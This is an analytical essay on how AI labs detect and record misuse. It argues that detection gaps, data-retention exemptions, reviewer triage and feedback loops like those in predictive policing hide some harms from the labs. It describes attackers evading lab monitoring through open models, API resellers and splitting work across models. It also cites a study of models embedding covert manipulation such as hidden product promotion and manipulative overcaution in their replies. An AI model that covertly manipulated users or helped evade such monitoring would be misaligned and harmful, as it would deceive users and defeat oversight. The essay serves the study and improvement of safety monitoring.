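# How gaps in misuse detection shape which harms AI labs recognize

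## How AI labs define, detect and record misuse

AI labs publish rules on how people may use their models and run automated systems to detect conversations that break those rules. Such misuse ranges from writing malware to running networks of fake news sites. Labs learn about misuse largely through these systems, and they draw on the detected cases when they revise their rules and decide what else to look for. If no system looks for a particular kind of misuse, the lab has no detected cases of it and may not recognize it, even if it is common.

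Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations in a week. In 100 of them, a user gets help with phishing messages, which pose as a bank or an employer to steal passwords. In another 100, a user gets help pressuring an elderly relative into changing a will. The lab has built a detector for phishing but none for pressure over wills. At the end of the week, it has records of perhaps 60 phishing cases, including the text, the accounts and what the lab did about each. It has no records of the will cases, or even a count of them, because nobody counted. An analyst who uses these records to plan next year's work will find phishing a well-documented problem and will have no reason to think about wills.

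### What counts as misuse

A lab's harm taxonomy is the list of harm categories it recognizes, with the definitions that its staff and software use to label, detect and report cases. This section uses Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, as its example because the company has publicly described most stages of this work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the closest public document to its taxonomy and groups its general prohibitions under fifteen headings, including weapons, fraud, surveillance and children's safety.

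"Misuse" in a lab's records covers more than most readers would expect, because some of these rules have little to do with harm to people. Anthropic's platform abuse rules forbid evading a ban, paying with a stolen card, reselling access, or training another AI model on Claude's output without permission. The version of its policy in force since November 12, 2026 also forbids sustained and needless cruelty toward the models.

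It also covers less, since a person can come to harm through a chatbot without misusing it. Someone who grows emotionally dependent on one has broken no rule. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 published taxonomies and put "malicious actors & misuse" in a different domain from "overreliance and unsafe use". The source documents presented 35% of the risks as unintentional and 34% as intentional. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week of December 2025, found markers of severe user vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Vulnerability is not yet harm, and the study treats it as something that amplifies other risks. It also estimated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. A system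 that looks for rule-breaking would miss most such people.

### From policy to case record and back

The process starts with the policy, which Anthropic's staff develop using what the company calls the Unified Harm Framework. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its five dimensions of impact as physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Staff also weigh how likely a misuse is and how large it could grow, and they use the framework as a lens "rather than a formal grading system". The dimensions are broad enough to cover almost any harm. Pressuring someone over their will, for example, does both economic damage and damage to autonomy. But a detector needs a definition of the conduct it should look for, which "economic" does not provide, so a lab's framework can cover a harm for which the lab has no category.

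The other tool is Policy Vulnerability Testing, in which outside experts probe the models and the rules for weak points. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), which covers work with partners such as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. Anthropic and its partners first choose the policy areas and possible misuses to test. The experts then write prompts, beginning with what an ordinary voter might ask and moving on to what a hostile user would try. They run each prompt several times and compare the answers with the policy. Afterwards both sides meet to identify gaps and decide which to fix first. In one round, on how elections are run, the testers found that an earlier Claude model gave wrong or outdated answers about voter registration, and Anthropic drew up about ten remedies. Because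 of the election work, Anthropic also added policy language on misinformation and interference and retrained the model that enforces the policy. It ran more than a dozen rounds of this testing for the 2024 elections.

This kind of testing matters here because it can begin before any case has been flagged. A specialist in elder abuse could raise the subject of wills on the first day. But somebody has to invite that specialist, and Anthropic concedes that the method takes enough time and money to limit how broadly it can test. To extend the method, the company had a language model write more questions modeled on the experts' own, more than 700 of them on elections in the European Union. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and judged 89% to be relevant. This produces more questions on topics that someone has already chosen, but it does not add new topics.

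A misuse detector is any automated system that marks conversations or accounts as possible misuse. Anthropic mainly uses Claude models prompted or fine-tuned as classifiers, each of which looks for a specific type of violation. Several run alongside a single conversation. To find images of child sexual abuse, the company compares a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image with databases of known material. Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. Each post in a propaganda operation can look innocent, for example, so the company also summarizes individual interactions and reviews an account's summaries together. It groups conversations by broad topic, and its investigators follow leads from partner organizations and public sources. A flagged case is a conversation or account that the lab's own detector has marked. An outside report is a case that reaches the lab from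 someone else, such as a victim or a journalist.

Review and action follow detection, and the two can overlap. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply, stop the reply, warn the user or close the account. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, Anthropic wrote that careful human review accompanied suspensions to prevent false positives (flags on harmless users). In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). People probably could not have reviewed each one carefully, so software presumably settles most of them.

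A flag also affects how long Anthropic keeps the evidence. The company keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, it may also use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which runs detection. Phishing cases it has caught may therefore help train its next phishing detector. Only a small part of the record becomes public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies in seven harm areas. The company chose the cases as the most notable and novel it had found and does not present them as typical.

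In the last step, Anthropic's investigators use their findings to change classifiers, policies and product safeguards, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* (2026) describes regular updates to both policy and detectors based on how people use the models. In August 2025, the company added a usage policy section on attacks against computers and networks because of risks set out in its first threat report, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025). In October 2026, it added a section on deceptive campaigns, after a year in which it had caught propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to help run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

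The second example is weaker evidence of discovery than it looks. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the policy already prohibited such campaigns, in rules scattered over four sections. The cases led the company to sharpen its definition of a harm it already recognized. Cases also don't drive every change. Anthropic named user feedback, new products and regulation among the influences on the 2025 revision. Still, a harm with no detected cases lacks the most direct route into the policy, so a gap in detection can reinforce itself.

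### What a count of flagged cases leaves open

In the imaginary week with 100 phishing conversations, the detector examines 8,000 of the 10,000 conversations. The other 2,000 pass through a channel where it does not run.

| | Phishing | No phishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Examined, not flagged | 20 | 7,880 | 7,900 |
| Not examined | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
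| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that involve the harm, whether or not it is caught (100 in 10,000, or 1%). Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases examined by the detector that it flags (60 of 80, or 75%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases examined by the detector that it does not flag (7,880 of 7,920, or about 99.5%). Coverage is the share of all harmful cases that the whole process detects and records. If reviewers make no mistakes, that is 60 of 100, or 60%. Coverage is lower than sensitivity because it also counts the 20 harmful cases that the detector did not examine.

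The lab sees only the top row's total, 100 flags. Let *N* be the number of conversations, *e* the share examined, *p* the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, and assume that phishing is as common in the examined traffic as elsewhere. Then

expected flags = *N* × *e* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)].

The lab knows *N* and probably *e*, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. A hundred flags could also come from a week with no phishing, if the detector wrongly flagged one in 80 of the 8,000 conversations it examined. Or they could come from a week with 500 phishing conversations, if the detector examined every conversation, caught a fifth of the phishing and flagged nothing else.

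Reviewing the flags helps with only part of this. Once reviewers have thrown out the 40 mistakes, the lab can estimate specificity quite closely, provided that phishing is rare, but it still can't estimate prevalence. Sixty confirmed cases could mean 100 real cases and a sensitivity of 60%, or 300 real cases and a sensitivity of 20%, because the confirmed count depends only on the product of the two. Appeals have the same limitation. Users filed 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. These figures give useful information about wrong flags, but not about misuse that the detectors missed.

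Real counts raise the same difficulty. In those six months Anthropic sent about 15,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, while 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Matching a known image is nearly mechanical, but detecting grooming requires interpreting how a conversation develops. Nobody can tell from the figures whether uploads of known images really outnumber those other cases by 65 to one or are just far easier to catch.

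Ban counts are even harder to interpret. Bans rose to 11.4 million in early 2026. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million for the previous half-year. The rise may reflect more misuse or better detection. It may also have little to do with harmful use, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban.

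### Three ways to miss a case

The table contains two kinds of failure, with 20 cases of each. In one kind, the detector examined a phishing conversation and did not flag it. A better classifier or a lower flagging threshold would catch some of these cases but would also produce more wrong flags.

Some known harms go undetected because they occur in traffic that nobody examines, and a better classifier would not fix this. Anthropic describes its hash matching as running on its first-party products, which would leave out at least some of the customers who reach Claude through other companies' cloud services. Some organizations also have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their text, so investigators cannot go back to a conversation later, even if a detector flagged it at the time. In June 2026 Anthropic changed those terms for its Mythos-class models and later models of similar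 capability, but not for any others.

Pressure over wills is an unrecognized harm because it has no category in the taxonomy, and so no detector for it exists. The table also includes its 100 conversations, nearly all in the "no phishing" column. Each of those that the detector examined and did not flag counts as a correct decision and slightly raises the specificity. A lab could perfect its phishing detector and examine every conversation without learning that these cases exist.

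*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policies to determine what each category classifies. All four categories in Microsoft's Azure filter and all four in Google's Gemini filters concern the model's output, while all 14 taken from Anthropic's policy concern the user's intent. Only 15 of the 174 concern the user's state, and none of those covers ongoing harm to the user by another person. One child-safety benchmark, KORA, has a category named for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition covers what the model must not say. A child who tells a chatbot about beatings at home has no bad intent, and the model's answer may be faultless, so categories based on intent or output would not apply.

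These seventeen taxonomies are only a sample, and a list may be incomplete for reasons other than carelessness. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mentioned an average of 8 of their 24 kinds of risk, and none mentioned all 24, partly because the documents differed in scope and focus. A lab may also train its model to answer such a child well without having a category for the case, but it would then have no count of how many children had written in.

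## Where cases of misuse drop out before they are counted

A case of misuse enters a lab's records only if it survives several stages. The lab must be able to examine the conversation, a detector must flag it, and a reviewer must confirm the flag. The number of recorded cases is therefore a product:

recorded cases = true cases × visible share × sensitivity × reviewed share.

The visible share is the fraction of true cases that occur where the lab's systems could recognize them, and the reviewed share is the fraction of correctly flagged cases that reviewers reach and confirm. In the imaginary week with 100 phishing conversations, the product is 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 60. Coverage is the last three factors multiplied together.

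If a lab has no detector for a harm, its detection sensitivity for that harm is zero, and it counts no cases. For other harms, the share of cases lost varies at every stage, so a lab's records can misrepresent which harms are common even when each record is accurate.

### Traffic that the lab cannot fully examine

Software still checks the traffic of business customers with zero data retention agreements, under which the lab keeps none of their text. Anthropic's real-time classifiers cover all of this traffic, according to its *Covered Models*. OpenAI also runs automated checks, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that these assess each interaction separately. Because the text isn't kept, no system can compare a new request with one from last week.

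Not storing requests makes some harms only slightly harder to detect and others nearly impossible. A request for help with a nerve agent is incriminating by itself, whether or not anyone stores it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows only across many requests. Similarly, a harassment campaign spread over three weeks may be unrecognizable even if software examines every message. The share of misuse a lab can see therefore depends on the type of harm as well as on the customer's contract.

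For this reason, Anthropic's new terms of June 2026 required 30 days' data retention on every cloud platform that offers its strongest models. Business customers objected, and in September the company began to relax the rule (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Retention remains the default, but some customers may for now use the Fable models without it in their internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI has been testing a similar idea, Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. If these systems work, they should catch many of the cases that single-message checks miss, at least for harms they have been set up to detect.

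Customers who use a model through another company's cloud are subject to additional rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that, for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days. On Azure, Microsoft lets approved customers apply for modified monitoring if they do not want the company to store their prompts and have people review them.

These exemptions probably hide less misuse than their share of traffic suggests. OpenAI and Microsoft both vet the customers who apply, and a romance scammer is unlikely to be approved. The harms undercounted most would be those that organizations themselves commit, such as unlawful monitoring of employees.

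Anyone can download and run open-weight models without sending any traffic to the lab that made them. A lab studying abuse of its own service can leave misuse of these models out of its "true cases", but a lab that wants to know which harms people commit with AI cannot. Writing about Anthropic's first year of threat data, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

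Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since observed attackers working outside the labs' normal channels. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the interface through which other software uses a model. Requests made through a reseller may still reach the lab, but under an account that does not belong to the attacker. If the reseller has many buyers, that account may mix their requests together, which makes reviewing it less informative.

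The NCSC learns of such attacks from the organizations they hit, where the current attack tools are easy to detect. So attacks could become more common while the number in a lab's records stays flat or falls.

### Work divided among several models

Someone who does use a monitored model may use it for only part of a job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian influence operation called Stop News, whose operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos and then prompts for a video generator. Videos with an AI-generated newsreader appeared on YouTube and TikTok, but OpenAI could not confirm which company's model had made them. In another case, people using Chinese-language accounts wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI does not know whether they went ahead.

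Actors who used several AI models typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with the others, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI then has evidence of the plan but not of its result, while the labs behind the other models may have only a series of ordinary requests. OpenAI said a "meaningful share" of threat activity fell in a gray zone of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

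An actor that splits its work between companies' models can also look like two actors. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. It later linked the people behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection. Without that report, each company would have recorded what looked like a separate, smaller actor.

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, OpenAI's February 2026 report, describes a case that shows how much can happen out of a lab's view. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports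 described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user wanted help with editing. Otherwise, its records might have shown only a refused request, which looks like a prevented harm. The campaign achieved little, as far as OpenAI could tell, and the YouTube videos its investigators found had fewer than ten views each. But OpenAI could not have learned the campaign's size or effect from the refused request.

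Cases drop out most often when people can assemble the harm from ordinary tasks, as with scams and influence campaigns. OpenAI still catches some of these cases. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025.

### What detectors miss

Sensitivity also varies between harms, even when the detector receives the whole conversation. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested both misuse detection products on the market and general-purpose models that they instructed to classify prompts as harmful or benign. They had no access to the monitoring systems that the main AI companies run.

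The BELLS benchmark contains 990 plainly worded prompts at three levels: benign, borderline and harmful. GPT-4 sorted the prompts first, and two AI safety experts then had to agree on each one labeled borderline or harmful. The benchmark also has more than 5,000 disguised versions, based on known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Specialized detection products often recognized familiar disguises but failed on plain requests. LLM Guard, one such product, flagged no more than about 3% of the plain harmful prompts in any category. The six general models did far better, but not for every harm.

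| Category of plain harmful prompt | Flagged by the six general models | Flagged by Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 100% | 70% |
| Fraud and deception | 93–100% | 87% |
| Malware and hacking | 90–100% | 80% |
| Disinformation | 70–80% | 47% |
| Privacy | 67–100% | 43% |
| Government decisions | 67–73% | 57% |
| Expert advice | 3–30% | 47% |

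Each category seems to have had about 30 harmful prompts, so one prompt accounts for about 3% and small differences mean little. The gap between weapons and expert advice is too large to be chance. It may have more to do with how models define harm than with how hard the prompts are to interpret, because Llama Guard 4 was weaker than the general models in most categories but flagged more of the expert-advice prompts than any of those models did. The general models could presumably interpret these prompts but did not classify them as harmful. A lab that relied on a model's general standard of harm would then record requests for expert advice much less reliably than weapons requests.

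These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Reasonable people could also side with the models against the benchmark's labels on some of the advice prompts. But if a lab's policy forbids such requests, its detector would still be applying a different definition from its policy.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) directly tested how much a detector depends on being told what to look for. The detector had to find "hidden intentions", which are manipulative patterns in a model's own replies, such as covert product promotion and invented claims of consensus. The task is similar to misuse detection because the detector must recognize conduct that can resemble ordinary text, but the exact figures do not carry over because the conduct is the model's rather than a user's.

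The researchers defined ten categories and wrote 400 prompts for each. They then set up two small language models to produce replies, half of them with a manipulation deliberately added, so that the correct answers were known. Ten larger models acted as judges. In one condition the researchers described the manipulation to look for, and in the other they asked only whether the reply was manipulative in any way. Four of the judges show the range of results:

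| Judge | Cases missed, category given | Cases missed, no category | Harmless replies flagged, category given | Harmless replies flagged, no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22% | 52% | 10% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15% | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 2% | 15% | 66% |

All ten judges became less accurate without the category. Four missed more of the manipulation, while five missed less but only by flagging far more harmless replies. Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of the manipulation because it also flagged two thirds of the harmless replies, which would make it useless on real traffic.

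Giving the judge all ten definitions at once helped only partly. With the list, o3 missed 33% of cases, compared with 22% when it had a single category to check and 52% when it had none. Without a category, the newer GPT-5.4 raised about half as many false alarms as GPT-4.1 but missed more cases (27% compared with 20%). So adding a harm to a long list may improve detection less than building a detector for it. And if a lab has only detectors for specific violations, nothing checks conversations about an unrecognized harm even for misuse in general.

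Both studies used single exchanges. Srivastav and colleagues expect detection to be harder in longer conversations, where manipulation can build up gradually, and they left languages other than English for later work. Sensitivity measured on short English exchanges may therefore overstate how much misuse a detector catches in long conversations in Indonesian, for example. OpenAI's cases include operators who wrote in Russian, Korean and Chinese, but these cases don't show what share of the misuse in those languages is detected.

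### Flags that reviewers do not reach

The rarer a harm is, the more of a detector's flags are wrong. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*,

precision = (*p* × *s*) / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)].

Srivastav and colleagues used this relation to estimate how their judges would do outside a balanced test. In a test where half of the replies were manipulatively overcautious, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of those replies, and 82% of its flags were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but 5% of replies were manipulative in this way, only about one flag in five would be correct.

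When given the category, GPT-4.1 on average missed 12% of cases and flagged 10% of harmless replies. To see how these error rates would affect reviewers, suppose a lab ran a detector with the same rates on 100,000 conversations.

- If 10,000 of them involved the harm, the detector would flag 8,800 real cases and 9,000 harmless conversations. A team that read 1,000 flags at random would find about 490 cases.
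- If 100 of them involved the harm, it would flag 88 real cases and 9,990 harmless conversations. The same team would find about nine.

For the time they spend, reviewers would find more than 50 times as many cases of the common harm as of the rare one. A manager who assigned reviewers by the number of cases they found would move them away from the rare harm, and they would then review a smaller share of its flags. A lab would probably not run a detector that flags a tenth of all harmless traffic. It would raise the threshold for a flag, which would leave reviewers less to check but make the detector miss more cases of misuse, so the missing cases would drop out at detection instead of at review.

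Restricted access to the text also limits review. At Anthropic, only a few approved reviewers may read the text that business customers must let it retain, and only through a controlled route such as a flag from an automated system. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff would not see the text even after a flag. The customer could investigate in its own systems and choose whether to share anything. That may work well when a customer discovers that an employee has been writing malware, but it works badly if the customer is the offender.

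OpenAI keeps flagged images of suspected child sexual abuse for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report apparent material of this kind. It makes no such exception for harms such as deceptive selling and workplace surveillance.

### Cases with too little evidence to analyze

A lab can count a case of misuse without being able to learn much from it. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would receive the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation. It could count a phishing case, for example, but could not tell from the alert whether the phishing was of an unfamiliar kind or fit the category poorly. A lab needs such details to improve its harm taxonomy.

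Deletion also limits what a lab can learn later. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes any business customers' text it has retained from its strongest models, unless a system has flagged the text or the law requires keeping it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for API use for up to 30 days by default. If a lab recognizes a new harm in June, it may be able to search this traffic back to May, but not to January. Most of the older conversations that survive are ones a detector flagged for a different reason.

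An influence campaign has to publish its material, so investigators can look for it outside the lab's own records. In one Russian case, OpenAI's staff matched six of seven tweets from a single prompt to posts on X, whose view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. Scams leave far less public evidence. For a Cambodian network that ran a fake dating agency, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed. Their messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. It called its evidence on scams fragmentary and hard to compare across cases.

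Private harms can leave little evidence. A person who gets help pressuring a relative over a will has no reason to post the result online or describe it to the chatbot afterward. Even if a detector flagged the conversation, an investigator might not be able to find out whether the will had changed.

### Two equally common harms

The losses multiply, so moderate differences at each stage can produce a large difference in the records. Suppose two harms each have 1,000 true cases in a year. The first is usually obvious from one message, and the lab has a good detector for it. The second builds up over weeks, and its detector produces many false alarms. The shares below are invented.

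| | First harm | Second harm |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visible share | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reviewed share | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recorded cases | 360 | 10 |

The first harm appears 36 times as common as the second, although its cases are at most five times as likely to get through any single stage. If only half of the second harm's records contained enough text to analyze, investigators would have five cases to study.

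Fixing only one stage would not help much. A perfect detector for the second harm would raise its count from 10 to 50, because half of the cases would still be hidden and reviewers would still reach only a tenth of the flags. Making every case visible would raise the count to 20, and reviewing every flag would raise it to 100.

Small counts also make trends hard to see. If the cases are independent, chance alone would move the second harm's count between about 4 and 16 in most years, so the harm could become a third more common without anyone noticing. An analyst also cannot correct the count by using the coverage rate of a harm that the lab understands better. Applying the first harm's coverage of 36% to the second harm's ten records would give an estimate of 28 cases, when the true number is 1,000.

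## How revising from flagged cases can reinforce the gaps

A lab that plans next year's detection from these counts will put more effort into the harm with 360 records than into the one with ten, although both are equally common. Next year's records will partly reflect that plan. Researchers have studied this kind of loop mainly in policing, where software sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime. A mathematical model from that work shows how far records can diverge from actual crime rates even when every record is accurate. The model applies to AI labs only by analogy, since nobody has tested it on a lab's data, and parts of the analogy are weak.

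### Outcomes that nobody learns

A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if a judge releases that person on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail to illustrate a general problem with labels, the recorded outcomes of cases. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one, so the labeled cases are not a random sample of all cases.

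Medicine has an older version of this problem, called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analyzed in 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a quick test is positive for 80 of them. If doctors order the definitive test only for those 80, every confirmed case in the hospital's records will have a positive quick test. The quick test will appear to catch every case, although it missed 20. A misuse detector will likewise appear to catch every case if reviewers read only the conversations it flags.

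*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation among the fields with this problem. In moderation, a platform learns how bad a post really is when a person reviews it. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes review queues that rank posts partly by predicted severity and predicted views. A post that the software wrongly scores as mild may wait so long that nobody discovers the error.

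OpenAI's early moderation system shows how an AI lab can both build this selection into its training data and limit it. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain that the company scored a large random sample of real traffic with its latest detector. People then labeled a subset made up of randomly drawn items, items with high scores in one of eight chosen categories, and items with scores near 0.5, where the detector was least certain.

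OpenAI had good reason to use the detector's scores, because self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of sampled prompts. Someone who read 10,000 random prompts would have found about four examples. Choosing by score captured up to 22 times as much rare content as random sampling. The random draw gave OpenAI some labels that did not depend on what the detector already recognized. But the labelers worked from a fixed taxonomy, so a conversation about pressuring a relative over a will would have gone into the training data as harmless, even if it came from the random draw.

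### A model of the loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one police officer and two regions, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random. If it is red, the officer patrols A, and if it is black, B.
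2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate of that region.
3. The drawn ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovered a crime, a new ball of the same color goes in with it.

The next day's draw uses the updated urn. The officer is unbiased and records everything correctly. The only flaw is that the region without a patrol adds nothing to the records that day.

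To apply the model to an AI lab, its parts need counterparts:

| Policing model | AI lab |
|---|---|
| Region | Harm category |
| Patrol | Detection effort, such as reviewers' hours or work on a detector |
| Crime the officer discovers | Flagged case that a reviewer confirms |
| Crime a resident reports | Outside report |
| Balls of one color | Recorded cases in one category |

If the two regions have the same crime rate, the officer should spend half the time in each. But in the model, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. The share does not depend on the crime rate. Suppose a lab starts with six recorded cases of one harm and four of another, and the two are equally common. Over many repetitions, the first harm's final share of the effort would average 60%, and 95% of the time it would fall between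 30% and 86%. If the lab started with 600 and 400 cases, the range would be about 57% to 63%. A larger initial record makes the result more predictable, but the average is still 60% when it should be 50%. An officer who chose the region by tossing a coin would eventually learn that the rates were equal.

Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The correct share of visits for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. If the officer starts by visiting both equally, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls. But the officer then visits B more often, and once B receives 52.4% of the visits, it supplies 54.8% of the discoveries, which now reflect both its higher crime rate and the extra visits. B's share of discoveries exceeds its share of visits at every split between zero and 100%, so its share of visits keeps growing, and in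 the limit all patrols go to B.

With rates this close, the split of patrols takes a very long time to approach its limit. On average, the number of balls for B grows in proportion to the number for A raised to a power, which is B's rate divided by A's. If each region started with 50 balls, B would have 60% of the patrols after about 7,000 discoveries and still only about 75% after ten million. With rates of 10% and 30%, B would have 90% after about 1,400 discoveries. The comparison of 10% with 11% shows that a small difference is enough to cause a runaway, but a lab would have more reason to worry about large differences.

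Discarding old cases speeds up the process. PredPol, a commercial policing program, gives more weight to recent crimes. To reflect this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of being removed each day when they simulated patrols in Oakland, California. A lab that plans only from last year's cases similarly discards older ones.

The Oakland data combined police records of drug crime with estimates of actual drug use from public health surveys. The urn started with 609 balls for the region with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the runner-up. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first region, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days. The researchers also compared the first region with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents. Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the first region,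 although its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. Its correct share was 61%, but it again received all the patrols. When the researchers ran PredPol instead of the urn, the shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct values.

### Adding outside reports

Residents also report crimes to the police, regardless of where officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to their urn model and found that they reduced the error but did not remove it.

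Suppose harm A has a rate of 0.1 and harm B a rate of 0.3, so that A accounts for 25% of the cases. Outside reports arrive at the true rates, and the lab gives them the same weight as its own discoveries. Let *x* be the share of detection effort that goes to A. In an average round, the record for A grows by 0.05*x* from discoveries and 0.05 from reports. The record for B grows by 0.15(1 − *x*) from discoveries and 0.15 from reports. The process settles when A's share of the new cases equals its share of the effort:

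*x* = (0.05 + 0.05*x*) / (0.35 − 0.1*x*).

This simplifies to *x*² − 3*x* + 0.5 = 0, and the solution between zero and one is about 0.177. A therefore receives 17.7% of the effort instead of 25%. Other weights give other results:

| Weight on outside reports | Long-run share of effort for harm A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 17.7% |
| 75% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 25% |

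Even a small weight on reports keeps A from disappearing. But in this example A gets its full share only if the lab ignores its own discoveries when allocating effort. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is also small when the rates are similar, although allocating effort by rate matters least then.

The table generously assumes that people report every harm in proportion to how common it is. If they reported A at half its true rate and B at its full rate, equal weighting would leave A with 9.4% of the effort. If nobody reported A, it would get no effort in the long run. Real reporting rates can differ by at least a factor of two. In American survey data for 2018, victims reported 61% of aggravated assaults to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

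Those figures appear in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), which tested what happens when a program learns only from victims' reports. Its simulation was based on a survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. The program moved its predicted hotspots away from some high-crime districts where few victims reported and toward districts where more did, even though patrols did not feed back into the data. Outside reports therefore have their own selection effect. In the case of the will, the relative may not know that a chatbot was involved, and so have no reason to contact the lab.

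### Correcting for effort

If two regions had equal crime rates and police spent 90% of their time in one and 10% in the other, they would discover nine times as many crimes in the first. Ensign and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the number of crimes discovered in each region by the share of police time spent there. Ninety crimes found with 90% of the time and ten found with 10% both give an estimate of 100. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper, and use it when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

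In the urn, the researchers got the same effect by randomly discarding each discovery with a probability equal to the share of patrols its region received. They exempted outside reports, which do not depend on patrols. With this correction, the Oakland urns settled close to the true shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct values, though with a lot of noise.

The correction cannot work for a category that gets no effort, because the lab would have to divide zero cases by zero effort, which is undefined. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels, even when the data include every factor that influenced the earlier decisions. One reason is that these corrections need every kind of case to have had some chance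 of selection.

A category that gets very little detection effort is nearly as hard to estimate. If it gets 1% of the effort, each case found counts as 100, so finding three cases instead of one raises the estimate from 100 to 300.

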